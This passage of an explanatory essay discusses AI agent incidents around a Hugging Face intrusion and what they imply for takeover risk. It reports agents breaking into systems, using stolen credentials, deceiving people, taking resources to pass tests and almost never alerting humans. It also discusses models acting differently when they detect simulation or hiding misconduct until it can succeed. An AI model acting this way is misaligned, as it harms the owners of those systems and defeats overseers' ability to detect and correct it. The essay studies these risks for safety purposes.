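The agents in these incidents had computers, passwords and internet access, and the worst they did was break into a company's systems and try to deceive a few people. None controlled an army or a country's electricity supply. Researchers can simulate such power, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently when the power is real.

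The Hugging Face investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR thinks a full investigation should answer. There is a little evidence on both sides. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines for ethical reasons, though it kept using stolen credentials. But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

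These cases show that AI systems sometimes take control of other people's resources without being told to, and that a goal as ordinary as passing a test can lead them to do it. They don't establish how often a much more capable system would do the same, because greater capability changes both the system and its opportunities. A system that is better at hacking could take more, but it could also solve more exercises honestly and so have less reason to cheat.

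One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. A more capable system might hide its misconduct or wait until it could succeed, as a coup plotter might wait until the president leaves the country. Measured rates would then fall for a while even if the danger was growing. They would also fall if developers were making their systems safer, so a declining rate is good news only if we have independent reason to think researchers would catch the misconduct.

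A large number of harmless tasks also can't rule out a catastrophe. None of the 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's simulation ended with Astra taking over a country, but none gave it an opportunity to do so. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of takeovers at about 1 in 18,000 tasks, but it doesn't apply here because there were no relevant trials. Harry Truman may likewise never have had an opportunity to take over the world.
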